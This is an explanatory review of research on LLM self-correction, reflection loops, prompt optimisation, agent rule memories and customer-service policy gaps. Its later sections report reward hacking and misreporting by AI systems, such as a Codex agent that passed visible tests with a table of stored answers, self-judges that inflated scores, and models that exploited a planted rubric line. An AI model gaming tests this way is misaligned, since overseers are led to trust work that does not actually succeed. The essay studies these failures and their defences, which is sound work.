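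Asking a model to find problems also implies that there are some, which can lead it to abandon a correct answer. This happens especially easily in multiple-choice tests, because the wrong options are often plausible.

A model can correct its answer even when it misidentifies the error. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16 friends, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first subtracts the four absent guests and then multiplies the other 12 by 0.75, which counts the absences twice and gives $18. In its review, the model identifies the error as its statement that the host needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, but that statement is correct and comes from the question. It then multiplies 16 by 0.75 and gets the right answer, $24.

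### What newer models change

Whether a second look helps depends on how often the first answer is right. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the relation as

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

where a is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose r is 40% and h is 3%. A model that starts at 60% gains about 14 points, but one that starts at 95% loses almost a point, because it has few errors to repair and many right answers to spoil.

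Zhang measured these shares for 29 open-weight models, including some that reason at length before answering. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on causal inference. On maths, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B repaired 130 wrong answers and spoiled 44 correct ones, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 and spoiled 31. But a length limit cut off Phi's reasoning in about half of its first attempts, so its result is weak evidence about models that can finish reasoning.

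Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested more capable models and found that the kind of task matters a great deal. The last two columns give percentages of all questions:

| Task and model | First answer | After revision | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Logic formulas, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
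| Hard multiple-choice reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Hard multiple-choice reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0% | 85.1% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Expert exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

In the logic task, the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a long formula comes out true. Finding such a combination is hard, but you can check one just by putting the values in, so the review doesn't have to repeat the reasoning that went wrong. Expert exam questions rarely allow such a check, and when Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its answers to them, it spoiled almost as many as it corrected.

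So the claim that models "cannot self-correct" is now too strong, although the explanation behind it fits the newer results well. Some of the gains may also come from extra computation. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with the same number of independent attempts, the test that debate had failed. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while they reason, which would leave fewer errors for a separate review to find.

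### What a test supplies

In Reflexion, an agent attempts a task, and an evaluator outside the model decides whether the attempt failed. If it did, the model reads the record of the attempt and writes a lesson, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt.

Shinn and colleagues tried this on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as cooling a tomato in the fridge. Their evaluator was a simple rule that counted an attempt as failed if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of retries, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks, a completion rate 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that retried without lessons. The agent without lessons often acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. The lessons removed almost all of these hallucinations.

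An experiment on 50 hard programming problems in the language Rust separated the lesson from the evidence:

| Runs tests | Writes a reflection | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Reflection alone made working programs worse, and Huang and colleagues later found a similar effect in reasoning. Tests alone didn't help, but combining them with reflection did, although each difference of eight percentage points is only four problems. On HotpotQA, having the model write a reflection added eight points over just showing it its last attempt. Both versions could retry until they were right.

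The test results don't depend on the model's assessment of its program. A simulator can also provide facts that the prompt omits, such as how far one push moves a pole, and it shows when a policy is good enough to leave unchanged.

Performance feedback doesn't explain why an attempt failed, so the model has to work that out. When Shinn and colleagues tried Reflexion on WebShop, a simulated online shop, they stopped after four attempts at each of 100 shopping tasks because the lessons the agent drew from its failures were unhelpful and it wasn't improving. Tests also miss cases that nobody thought to try. The model wrote its own tests for the programming problems, and on MBPP, a set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed them were wrong. GPT-4 scored 77.1% on MBPP with Reflexion and 80.1% without it.

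### GEPA: revising the prompt

GEPA makes more use of what an evaluation produces along the way. A compiler, for example, writes an error message before the score becomes zero, and this message may say exactly what went wrong. GEPA collects such text and uses it to rewrite a prompt:

1. It picks a prompt from a pool and runs it on a few training examples.
2. A model reads the prompt, the full record of those runs, the scores and the comments, and writes a new prompt.
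3. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same examples. If the average score rises, the prompt joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a separate set of examples.
4. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the separate set.

The choice in step 1 is unusual because GEPA finds the best prompts for each example and picks among them, favouring those that are best on more examples. A prompt with a mediocre average score therefore remains a candidate if it is the only one that solves a difficult example.

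With Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, GEPA raised the average score on four tasks by 12.4 points. When Agrawal and colleagues instead always revised the prompt with the best average score, the gain was 6.1 points. Both versions wrote reflections in the same way, so about half of the improvement depended on how GEPA chose which prompt to revise.

GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score across six tasks from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning on the same model reached 48.9 with 24,000 runs per task, about six times as many as GEPA used on average. Reinforcement learning did better only on competition maths, where it scored 38.0 and GEPA scored 32.0.

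GEPA mostly adds detail that the original prompts lacked. On HotpotQA, one of the original prompts had a single line telling the model to produce a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA's version explains that this is the second of two searches, that the query should look for documents the first search missed, and that it shouldn't merely paraphrase the question. With new prompts, GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 38 to 69. Someone who knew what the query was for could have written much of GEPA's version at the start, so Huang and colleagues' point about poor first prompts also applies here. GEPA, however, had to derive these instructions from the results.

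A harmful line is harder to find in a prompt than in a program. A reader can follow a heater policy line by line, but has to run a prompt to find out whether a stray remark does damage. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA searched for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths. The resulting prompt described the task correctly, but it also mentioned that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer.

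### Rules for the next task

Each of Reflexion's lessons applies to only one task. Meta-Policy Reflexion turns these lessons into general rules, and the agent reads the relevant ones before it acts. A separate check also uses the rules to block any action that the environment or the user doesn't allow, and the agent then tries again or falls back on a safe action.

Wu and colleagues ran both methods on ALFWorld with Qwen3-32B. On 60 training tasks, the new method reached 100% by the third round, while Reflexion reached 88.3% by the fifth. The more important test used 74 other tasks:

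| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Reflexion, six rounds on these tasks | 86.9% |
| Rules from the training tasks, one attempt | 87.8% |
| The same rules, with invalid actions blocked | 91.4% |

The rules evidently carried over, since a single attempt did as well as six rounds of task-specific lessons. But Wu and colleagues don't report how the agent did on these 74 tasks without rules, or with blocking alone. The gain from blocking is between two and three tasks.

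Blocking removes invalid actions but not false rules. A rule that sends the agent to search the fridge for a book passes the check, because opening a fridge is allowed. The list also only ever grows:

new rules = old rules + rules from the latest failure

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may be redundant or inconsistent, and leave checking and pruning them to future work.

### When a stored lesson is false

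A false lesson can prevent its own correction, as the rule against combining tier-3 gems did in *Learn2Play Bench*. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this self-reinforcing error and warns that it gets worse the longer an agent runs.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) tests such a belief directly, applying the deletion test for a maladaptive rule to written notes instead of code. An agent in a building game had noted that placing blocks wouldn't stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this from its notes, its score for the tallest tower rose significantly.

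*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examines old Reflexion logs from GPT-3.5 for false lessons. In 16 ALFWorld tasks, the agent kept writing nearly the same lesson, and none of its 121 lessons mentioned the right object. One task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. This task appeared at the start of every attempt, but all 14 lessons were about a tomato and a microwave.

When Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks without memory, the agent solved two of them on the first attempt, where it had previously needed seven or eight. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, and the researchers conclude that these were too hard. But their counts imply that the original agent solved ten of those 14 within ten attempts, despite its false lessons. The rerun may have differed in some other way, or the memory may have helped even when it contained the wrong object, so harm is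 clear in only two tasks.

GPT-4o mini, a newer but still small model, always named the right object but also solved only two of the tasks. Replacing the older model's diagnosis with failed actions copied from the log raised correct mentions of the object from 0% to 86%, and the model then solved three tasks.

Better evidence comes from Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Their agents wrote guidance from records of earlier tasks, and either discarded it after use or stored it for later tasks:

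| Model and test | Discarded | Stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance gave better results every time, and the weaker model gained the most. Across three models and three tests, agents that stored only raw records of what happened also did better on average (53.5%) than agents that stored only rules drawn from those records (49.0%). A record of a failed action stays accurate even if the agent misunderstood why it failed.

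Deleting a false rule may not get rid of it. While the rule is in use, it shapes the agent's actions, and those actions go into the records. A model that later reads the records can infer the same rule again. Wang and colleagues found that faulty rules tended to follow earlier faulty ones, which fits this account but doesn't prove it.

Success can also mislead an agent. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a robot learned to put a pen in a holder. In four of its seven successful training runs, the success signal came during a late adjustment, when the pen already seemed to be in place. The stored lesson recommended late adjustments, despite a note that the cause was unclear, and the robot then succeeded in only 5 of 20 tests.

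An outside check on each new rule can catch some of these errors. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model extract written rules for deciding damage appeals at a parcel carrier, then revised them using human reviewers' decisions. They kept a revision only if the revised rules still handled the cases that earlier rules had got right. Accuracy still fell from 90% to 70% in the fifth round. The rules treated the liability code on the screen as the original, but reviewers had sometimes already changed it. Because people had already decided the same cases, the fall was visible at once, and the next round corrected the rule.

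## Customer-service rules that leave gaps

The parcel carrier's rules had to be extracted from past decisions, but many companies already have written rules that they want an agent to follow. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when those rules differ from what the company actually requires. In this paper, a "policy" is a document of rules in ordinary English, which the agent has to interpret.

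In the main example, an airline's rules let an agent offer a $50 certificate to an eligible customer who complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel the booking. If a customer complains about a delay but wants to keep her booking, an agent that follows the text closely offers her nothing, although in this test the airline is supposed to want her compensated.

### Following the rules and still failing

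Choi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In an *execution failure*, the agent breaks the written rules, perhaps because it planned badly or never looked up the relevant clause. In an *alignment failure*, the agent follows the written rules and still does the wrong thing, because the text is incomplete, ambiguous or mistaken.

To define the gap, they treat both the written rules and the company's real requirements as functions that permit or deny each action in each situation:

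gap = all pairs (situation, action) where written rules and requirements disagree

A more careful agent will have fewer execution failures, but it may have more alignment failures, since it follows the faulty clause every time.

### Four gaps in two sets of rules

The test set extends τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent looks things up and makes changes with software tools, and an answer key lists the changes it should make. Earlier audits had found tasks where the key contradicts the written rules. Choi and colleagues kept these keys and treated them as the company's real requirements. They found four gaps, in three classes:

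| Class | Written rule | What the answer key requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | Travel insurance covers cancellation for health or weather reasons | It covers other reasons too, such as a work conflict |
| Missing exception | Customers can exchange an item only for a different version of the product | A customer can exchange a broken chair for an identical one |
| Missing exception | A changed booking must keep its destination | A customer can switch between two New York airports |
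| False dependency | Compensation for a delay goes to customers who want to change or cancel | It doesn't depend on wanting to change or cancel |

Ten of the original tasks involve one of these gaps. For each, Choi and colleagues wrote three "sister tasks": a simpler version, one with different details (usually another customer), and one with added complications.

Four gaps are not many, and both sets of rules are simpler than real ones. *DRIP-R* (2026) uses a real retailer's rules, spread over several documents. These rules score 11.89 on a readability scale where higher scores mean harder text, compared with 7.94 to 9.55 for the rules in earlier benchmarks.

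### From a vague clause to exact conditions

PolicyBank leaves the company's document alone and keeps a separate set of notes on how to apply it:

1. A second model, the Policy Agent, reads the written rules and the tool descriptions and writes the first notes. Each covers one use of one tool, so cancelling with insurance has its own note.
2. The customer-service agent looks up the relevant notes when a customer makes a new request.
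3. After the task, the Policy Agent reads the full record and a developer's feedback, which consists of a pass or fail and a sentence about what should have happened.
4. The Policy Agent adds a note, revises one or changes nothing.

The notes have a fixed format. After the complaint about the delay, one might read:

- *Trigger:* the customer complains about a delayed flight.
- *Check first:* whether the flight was delayed, and how many passengers are on the booking.
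- *Eligibility:* the customer is a silver or gold member, has travel insurance or flies business class.
- *Action:* offer $50 per passenger.
- *Key insight:* the customer doesn't have to want to change or cancel.

The last line contradicts the most literal reading of the airline's document. Most rule memories for agents, such as those in the previous section, store advice on doing a task better, on the assumption that the given rules are correct.

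### Results

Choi and colleagues compared PolicyBank with an agent without memory and with three existing memory systems. Synapse retrieves records of successful runs, Agent Workflow Memory extracts plans from them, and ReasoningBank stores lessons from successes and failures. These are the success rates on the sister tasks:

| Method | Airline, Gemini 3 Pro | Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | Retail, Gemini 3 Pro | Retail, Claude Opus 4.5 |
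|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1% | 30% | 31% | 47% |
| Synapse | 2% | 33% | 36% | 27% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 1% | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| ReasoningBank | 23% | 45% | 64% | 45% |
| PolicyBank | 74% | 72% | 83% | 78% |

PolicyBank did best in every column. Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory learn only from successes, and an agent that fails every task involving a certain gap has no successes to learn from. The paper's summary that existing systems score near zero holds only for those two systems, and only with Gemini on the airline tasks.

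Each sister task came right after the task it was based on, so the results show that the agent can apply a recent correction to a similar case, but not how well the correction lasts.

Choi and colleagues also report that PolicyBank closes up to 82% of the gap to a "human oracle", an agent that receives a clarification written by the researchers. That figure comes from Gemini's single-attempt scores on the airline tasks:

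(74 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 0.82

A company also needs its agent to treat the same case the same way every time. The agent's chance of succeeding in all four attempts at a task was 48% with PolicyBank and 87% with the human clarification. By this measure, PolicyBank closed only 55% of the gap.

An agent may not follow a rule even when the rule is correct. In *TellOnce* (2026), coding agents that received a user's complete written preferences followed only 55.0% of those that applied. Turning the preferences into checks that ran during the work raised the rate to 70.1%.

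### What the developer's sentence adds

The most informative ablation varied the feedback. It used Gemini on the airline sister tasks:

| Feedback | Succeeds once | Succeeds four times out of four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
| Pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| Pass or fail, with an explanation | 74% | 48% |
| Clarification written by the researchers | 90% | 87% |

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show the Policy Agent which clause was wrong. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) describes a case from the same benchmark in which GPT-5 took the delay rule to mean that it had to change the booking before it could offer compensation. It changed the flights and issued a certificate for the right amount, $150, but the run scored zero because the answer key didn't include the flight change. From the score alone, an agent could easily conclude that the certificate was the mistake.

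The developer knows what the company wants, so a sentence from the developer can supply a fact that is missing from both the document and the score. In the grid worlds, the added description of the two special cells supplied such a fact.

Explanations differ in how much they leave the Policy Agent to infer. Choi and colleagues give two examples. "Compensation should have been offered for this task" identifies the right action but doesn't give the reason. "Compensation should be offered regardless of modification intent" practically states the missing rule, so the Policy Agent only has to put it in the right note. They don't compare the two kinds of explanation.

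The Policy Agent's instructions also contain strong hints. One passage describes insurance that should cover more than the listed reasons for cancelling. Another states that a phrase like "if user wants to X" often describes the situation rather than setting a condition. These hints match the insurance and delay gaps, which account for 18 of the 21 airline sister tasks. If the pass-or-fail version had the same hints, they weren't enough without an explanation. But PolicyBank might do worse on gaps that its designers hadn't seen.

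The comparison with ReasoningBank may be uneven too, since the paper doesn't specify whether ReasoningBank received the explanations. If it received only pass/fail results, its 23% should be compared with PolicyBank's 31%. In that comparison, ReasoningBank was more consistent, succeeding in all four attempts on 10% of tasks, while PolicyBank did so on none.

### Feedback outside the test

Developers and users often explain less than this. *LiveAsset* (2026) analysed 331 messages in which people corrected coding agents or clarified what they wanted. In 135 of them (40.8%), the person pointed out a problem without stating any requirement. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026), from the bank BMO, describes similar feedback on a system that audits mortgage documents. Experts flag a wrong case and give the correct output but don't state the general rule.

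Feedback can help an agent even when it only reports whether an attempt passed or failed. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an agent four attempts at each of 97 banking tasks and a memory that lasted between attempts. With only pass-or-fail feedback, Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as without memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often.

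The second figure is weak evidence that the agent learned general rules, because it faced the same task again after receiving the solution. Even so, it never solved 62 of the 84 tasks it had failed without memory. The feedback was also always correct by design, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

### How far a correction should reach

A correction can fit several rules. In an example from *CRAFT* (2026), a robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop near the edge of a table, and its owner says, "Not there." The owner wants drinks kept away from the laptop, but the robot could just as reasonably learn to keep them away from the edge.

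PolicyBank's insurance note originally allowed cancellation only for health or weather reasons. After feedback on task 44, the Policy Agent extended it to other reasons, and the agent then passed the sister tasks. But the new note was too broad, and at task 47 the agent cancelled a booking for a customer whose voluntary reason didn't qualify. The Policy Agent used the feedback on that mistake to distinguish unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones.

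The loop narrowed the rule only because a suitable case came up and a developer marked it wrong. In real use, a customer who gets an undeserved refund is unlikely to complain, so overly generous rules may last longer than overly strict ones.

It is also unclear whether the new boundary is right. In one related task, the agent is supposed to accept "change of plans" as a reason, which sounds voluntary. Choi and colleagues' clarifications also differ. One extends the insurance to "legitimate unforeseen circumstances", while a longer version in the appendix extends it to anyone who gives a reason.

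A learned condition can pass every test and still be too narrow. All three sister tasks for the airport gap involve a switch from LaGuardia to JFK. A note that allowed only this switch would pass all three, but an agent following it would still turn away a customer who wanted to switch between two Chicago airports.

The original tasks help detect some rules that are too broad. Gemini's success on the 50 airline tasks rose from 66% to 70% with PolicyBank, so the notes evidently did no great damage. But four of those tasks involve a gap that the agent has already had feedback on, and gains on these could hide a few new mistakes like the one at task 47.

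Shu and colleagues check for such mistakes directly. They divide cases into categories and reject a revision if any category falls too far:

success after revision ≥ (1 − ε) × success at the start of the run

Here ε is the drop they tolerate. They always compare against the start of the run, because small losses would otherwise add up. If each revision were compared with the previous one and lost 5%, ten revisions would leave about 60% of the original success rate (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). They also retest a sample of cases that earlier revisions fixed. These checks protect only the categories that already have test cases.

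### When the developer may be wrong

PolicyBank has no independent check on the developer's explanation. If the explanation is wrong, the Policy Agent can turn it into a precise note, which the agent will apply to every similar customer. Choi and colleagues leave unreliable feedback to future work, but their test set shows that experts can easily disagree about the correct rule.

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, had audited the same benchmark and reached the opposite conclusion about two of the gaps, that the written rules were correct and the answer keys were wrong. In their version, the customer who keeps a delayed booking gets no certificate, and the chair has to be exchanged for a different one. Princeton's cleaned set of airline tasks, described on its *Benchmark* page, also excludes cases where the answer key grants certificates even though the required conditions aren't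 met.

Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, has since changed some answers too. Its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes fixes to "incorrect expected actions and ambiguities", many based on outside audits. According to Cao, the new version removes the certificate from two of the delay tasks that Choi and colleagues used, and the expected action in the airport task is now to cancel and rebook instead of changing the booking.

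Cao considers the delay rule ambiguous and both readings defensible. He proposes adding a sentence to require a completed change or cancellation for compensation. Choi and colleagues clarify that compensation doesn't depend on wanting a change or cancellation. Cao finds that no reading of the written rules supports the answer key for the insurance case in task 44.

The original answer key may not follow one consistent rule. In another task, a business-class customer has a delayed flight and doesn't ask to change or cancel it. The written rules list business class as one of the grounds for compensation, so as Choi and colleagues read them, she should get a certificate, but under the answer key she gets nothing. Their full clarification leaves business class off the list, which may resolve the conflict but also changes who is eligible.

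This means the high scores measure agreement with the answer key, which may not match what the airline would want. PolicyBank still tests whether an agent can adopt a developer's interpretation and apply it to new customers.

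## When the score is wrong or noisy

An agent that matches a faulty answer key gets full marks, even if its actions aren't what the airline wanted. Any refinement loop has this weakness because it uses scores to evaluate policies. If the score rewards the wrong behavior, a bad rule can raise it. Even a well-designed score can mislead when it comes from only a few episodes, because those episodes may have been easy.

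### A thousand points for standing still

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that is supposed to hop forward as fast as it can. It earns a point for every step it stays upright and more for forward speed, over an episode of up to 1,000 steps, so a policy that only stands still gets a return of about 1,000. *CAMEL* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that an unstable forward gait may earn less, even though it is closer to what a good policy does.

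They had Gemini 2.0 write five policies for each of three simulated robots, ran each policy for one episode, and had people choose the best one from videos:

| Robot | Policy people chose | Highest-scoring policy | Trained expert network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 408.26 | 1,006.95 | 3,244.59 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 224.70 | 1,020.58 | 3,964.51 |
| Ant (four legs) | 382.03 | 612.22 | 5,240.79 |

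The reviewers did not choose the highest-scoring policy for any of the three robots. The Hopper policy they chose kept hopping, while the highest scorer's return of 1,006.95 is about what standing still would earn. A loop like PromptPO, which passes on only the policy with the best return, would have continued from the highest scorer each time.

Zhao and colleagues used the chosen policies to guide a learning algorithm. They didn't try the highest-scoring policies for comparison, so it's unclear how much the reviewers' choices helped. On Walker2d, even the chosen policy mostly stood or tilted, and the algorithm did about as well without its guidance.

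Hopper's score works well for strong policies, since the expert hops and scores three times as much as a robot that stands still, but it is less reliable for weak ones. A model that starts from the standing policy and makes small changes will probably see the return drop before it rises, because the robot falls over in its first attempts at hopping. On NoiseWorld's boards 4 and 5, any policy that came close to the hidden sequence had the same problem.

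Standing still for points is a mild case of reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it was meant to measure. Reward hacking is best known from training, where the network's weights change. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that it can also arise when a system selects among outputs or revises a prompt. A refinement loop does both without changing the model's weights.

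### A judge who has read the earlier drafts

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, measured this in a loop like Self-Refine, where one model acts as both author and judge. They started from 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge commented on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10 using a written rubric, and the author then rewrote it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each produced 92 sequences of essays.

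Human readers with humanities backgrounds scored the same essays under the same rubric. Three readers scored each essay, and none saw more than one essay from the same sequence.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge scored the rewritten essays much higher than the readers did, and its scores stayed high in the last round, when the readers' scores fell. Grammar and punctuation was the only category in which both sets of scores kept rising.

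Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier exchange, scored the essays much as the readers did. So the model could judge an essay reasonably well, and the inflation came from its taking part in the exchange. The inflation was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suspect that sharing the same history leads author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way.

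In a run printed in the paper, the judge was both too generous and noisy. Its score for details rose from 5 to 8 after a rewrite that mostly swapped one phrase for another. Two rounds later, the author returned the essay unchanged, and its score fell from 9 to 7.

GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the readers gave its essays higher scores in the later rounds. Both models are now long out of date. Newer studies have looked at programs, which are scored by automatic tests instead of a judge.

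### A compiler made of stored answers

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, 30 programming projects that ranged from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see a written description and a set of tests, each of which checked one feature. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination. The measure of reward hacking is

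gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

One project was to write a compiler for the language C. A single run with Codex produced both of these programs:

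| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| A real compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| A table of stored answers, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

To write the second program, the agent ran the visible test cases through an existing compiler and saved the output in a table. The search ranked programs by their score on those cases, so it chose this exploit over the real compiler it had already found.

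Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote parts that worked separately but not together. One database program, for example, passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Many programmers would call that a bug the visible tests missed, so the gap between visible and hidden pass rates overstates how often agents game their tests.

More refinement doesn't reliably help. In an earlier study, which *SpecBench* includes as an appendix, GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the program by itself, and the hidden score was the speed of a full training job that used it. The share of tasks where the visible score improved was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share where the hidden score improved after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100. Some of the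 improvements that showed up only in the visible score were probably real speedups to a program that takes up little of the job's total time.

The same study tested reflection as a remedy. At random moments, the model reviewed its progress for signs that it was exploiting the score, though the loop still rewarded any exploit it recognised. With a 15% chance of a review after each step, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. With a 10% or 20% chance it didn't fall at all, which suggests that the drop at 15% was partly luck. On a second set of tasks, from programming contests, the hacking rate was higher with a review after every new best score (64.8%) than without reviews (44.1%).

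Improving the visible tests also had mixed effects. Tests that combined features reduced the gap on the database project from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler grew by 25 points.

Users of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, have met the same problem. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), one program created its own kind of list and redefined what "length" meant. A critique agent caught many loopholes before the search began, but others turned up during it. Wrong tests can also lead a model to spoil a correct program. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test cases and found that even recent models followed them in a considerable number of cases. In the shared-resource games, Gallego saw no reward hacking in ordinary runs, but found it was possible when he told a model to look for ways to do it.

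One defence is to hide the selection score from the agent. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 propose 99 rewrites of a research agent's code. The agent saw public scores while it worked, but the loop kept a rewrite only if the agent's results improved on hidden data. On GPU programs not used for selection, the hacking rate fell from 55% to 32%, or from about 21 cases in 38 to 12. The rewrites also added a reminder that hidden tests exist, so the experiment doesn't show which change reduced the hacking.

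A system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) has a second agent read each program that passes its tests. If this agent suspects an exploit, the search can't build new programs from that one. Without this check, all later programs could inherit an exploit from a single program with an inflated score.

### Letting the model repair the rubric

Both defences leave the faulty score as it is. Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, has the model rewrite the instructions that define a good answer:

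1. The model does the task under the flawed rubric.
2. It assesses its answer against that rubric.
3. It reads the task, rubric, answer and assessment, and writes a new rubric.
4. It does the task again with only the new rubric.

In the main experiment, models wrote pieces such as film reviews under a detailed rubric for style. Gallego had added a line of code to the rubric that promised a perfect score to any text containing a certain word, such as "exorbitant". The table gives the share of texts that contained the word, over 48 tasks per model:

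| Model | Flawed rubric | Flawed rubric, told not to exploit it | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 67% | 62% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 71% | 46% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 19% | 8% |
| Mistral Small | 57% | 50% | 0% |

The average fell from 59% to 3.2%, and a model judge rated the new texts as good as the old ones or better. Gallego also planted a line in the instruction files of two coding agents, such as one telling them to end everything they wrote with a question. The agents obeyed in 69% of cases at first and in none after the file was revised, though each agent had only eight tasks.

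Gallego acknowledges that he planted these flaws to be easy to detect, that real ones are often subtler, and that the method works better with some models than with others. The repair was also easier because the planted line in the rubric was marked as internal and not for release, while step 3 asked for a rubric that other models could use. A model could therefore drop the line as private without recognising it as a flaw. Gallego didn't test models that rewrote the rubric without steps 1 and 2, so it's unclear whether exploiting the flaw first helps a model find it.

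Hopper would be a harder test. Staying upright deserves some credit there, so the model would have to work out how much to give instead of just deleting an odd line from the score. Someone would also need to check the new score, since a model that can rewrite the goal can make it easier to meet.

### The luckiest of 50 policies

Now suppose the score measures exactly the right thing. A loop has produced 50 policies, and all of them are equally good, with a true average return of 200. Returns vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 30. If the loop runs each policy for 10 episodes, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one, is

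30 / √10 ≈ 9.5

Some policies will get easy episodes and score above 200, and others will score below it. The highest of 50 such averages is typically about 2.25 standard errors above the true value:

2.25 × 9.5 ≈ 21

So the winner scores about 221, and the loop seems to have found a policy 21 points better than average, although no policy is better than any other. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Its size depends on how many policies the loop compares and how long it tests them:

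| Policies compared | Overstatement with 10 episodes each | With 100 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 50 | 21 | 7 |
| 100 | 24 | 8 |

Real policies differ in quality, and then part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the part that isn't. If each policy's luck is independent, it comes down to

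overstatement = k × e² / √(s² + e²)

where e is the standard error, s is the standard deviation of the policies' true quality, and k is 2.25 for 50 policies. With s = 0 this gives the 21 points above. With s = 30 it gives only about 6, because the winner is then mostly a better policy and only partly a lucky one. Luck therefore matters most when the candidates are nearly equal, as they often are once a loop has fixed the obvious faults.

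The solution is to run the winner on fresh episodes that were not used to choose it. In the example, its expected score drops back to 200. The standard error is 9.5 with ten fresh episodes and 3 with a hundred. The 2,000-episode robustness test in Carvalho and Nolfi's study works this way. If the loop then uses these episodes to choose between policies, it needs new ones to evaluate the winner.

Hu and Tang measured how large the effect is in practice. They ran GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method, with small Qwen models and only 16 validation cases, then tested its prompts on 600 cases it had never used. These are the gains in percentage points:

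| Task | Gain on GEPA's own cases | Gain on fresh cases |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Classifying bank customers' queries | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School maths | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Classifying questions, starting from GEPA's best prompt | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Classifying queries, starting from GEPA's best prompt | 25.0 | 4.1 |

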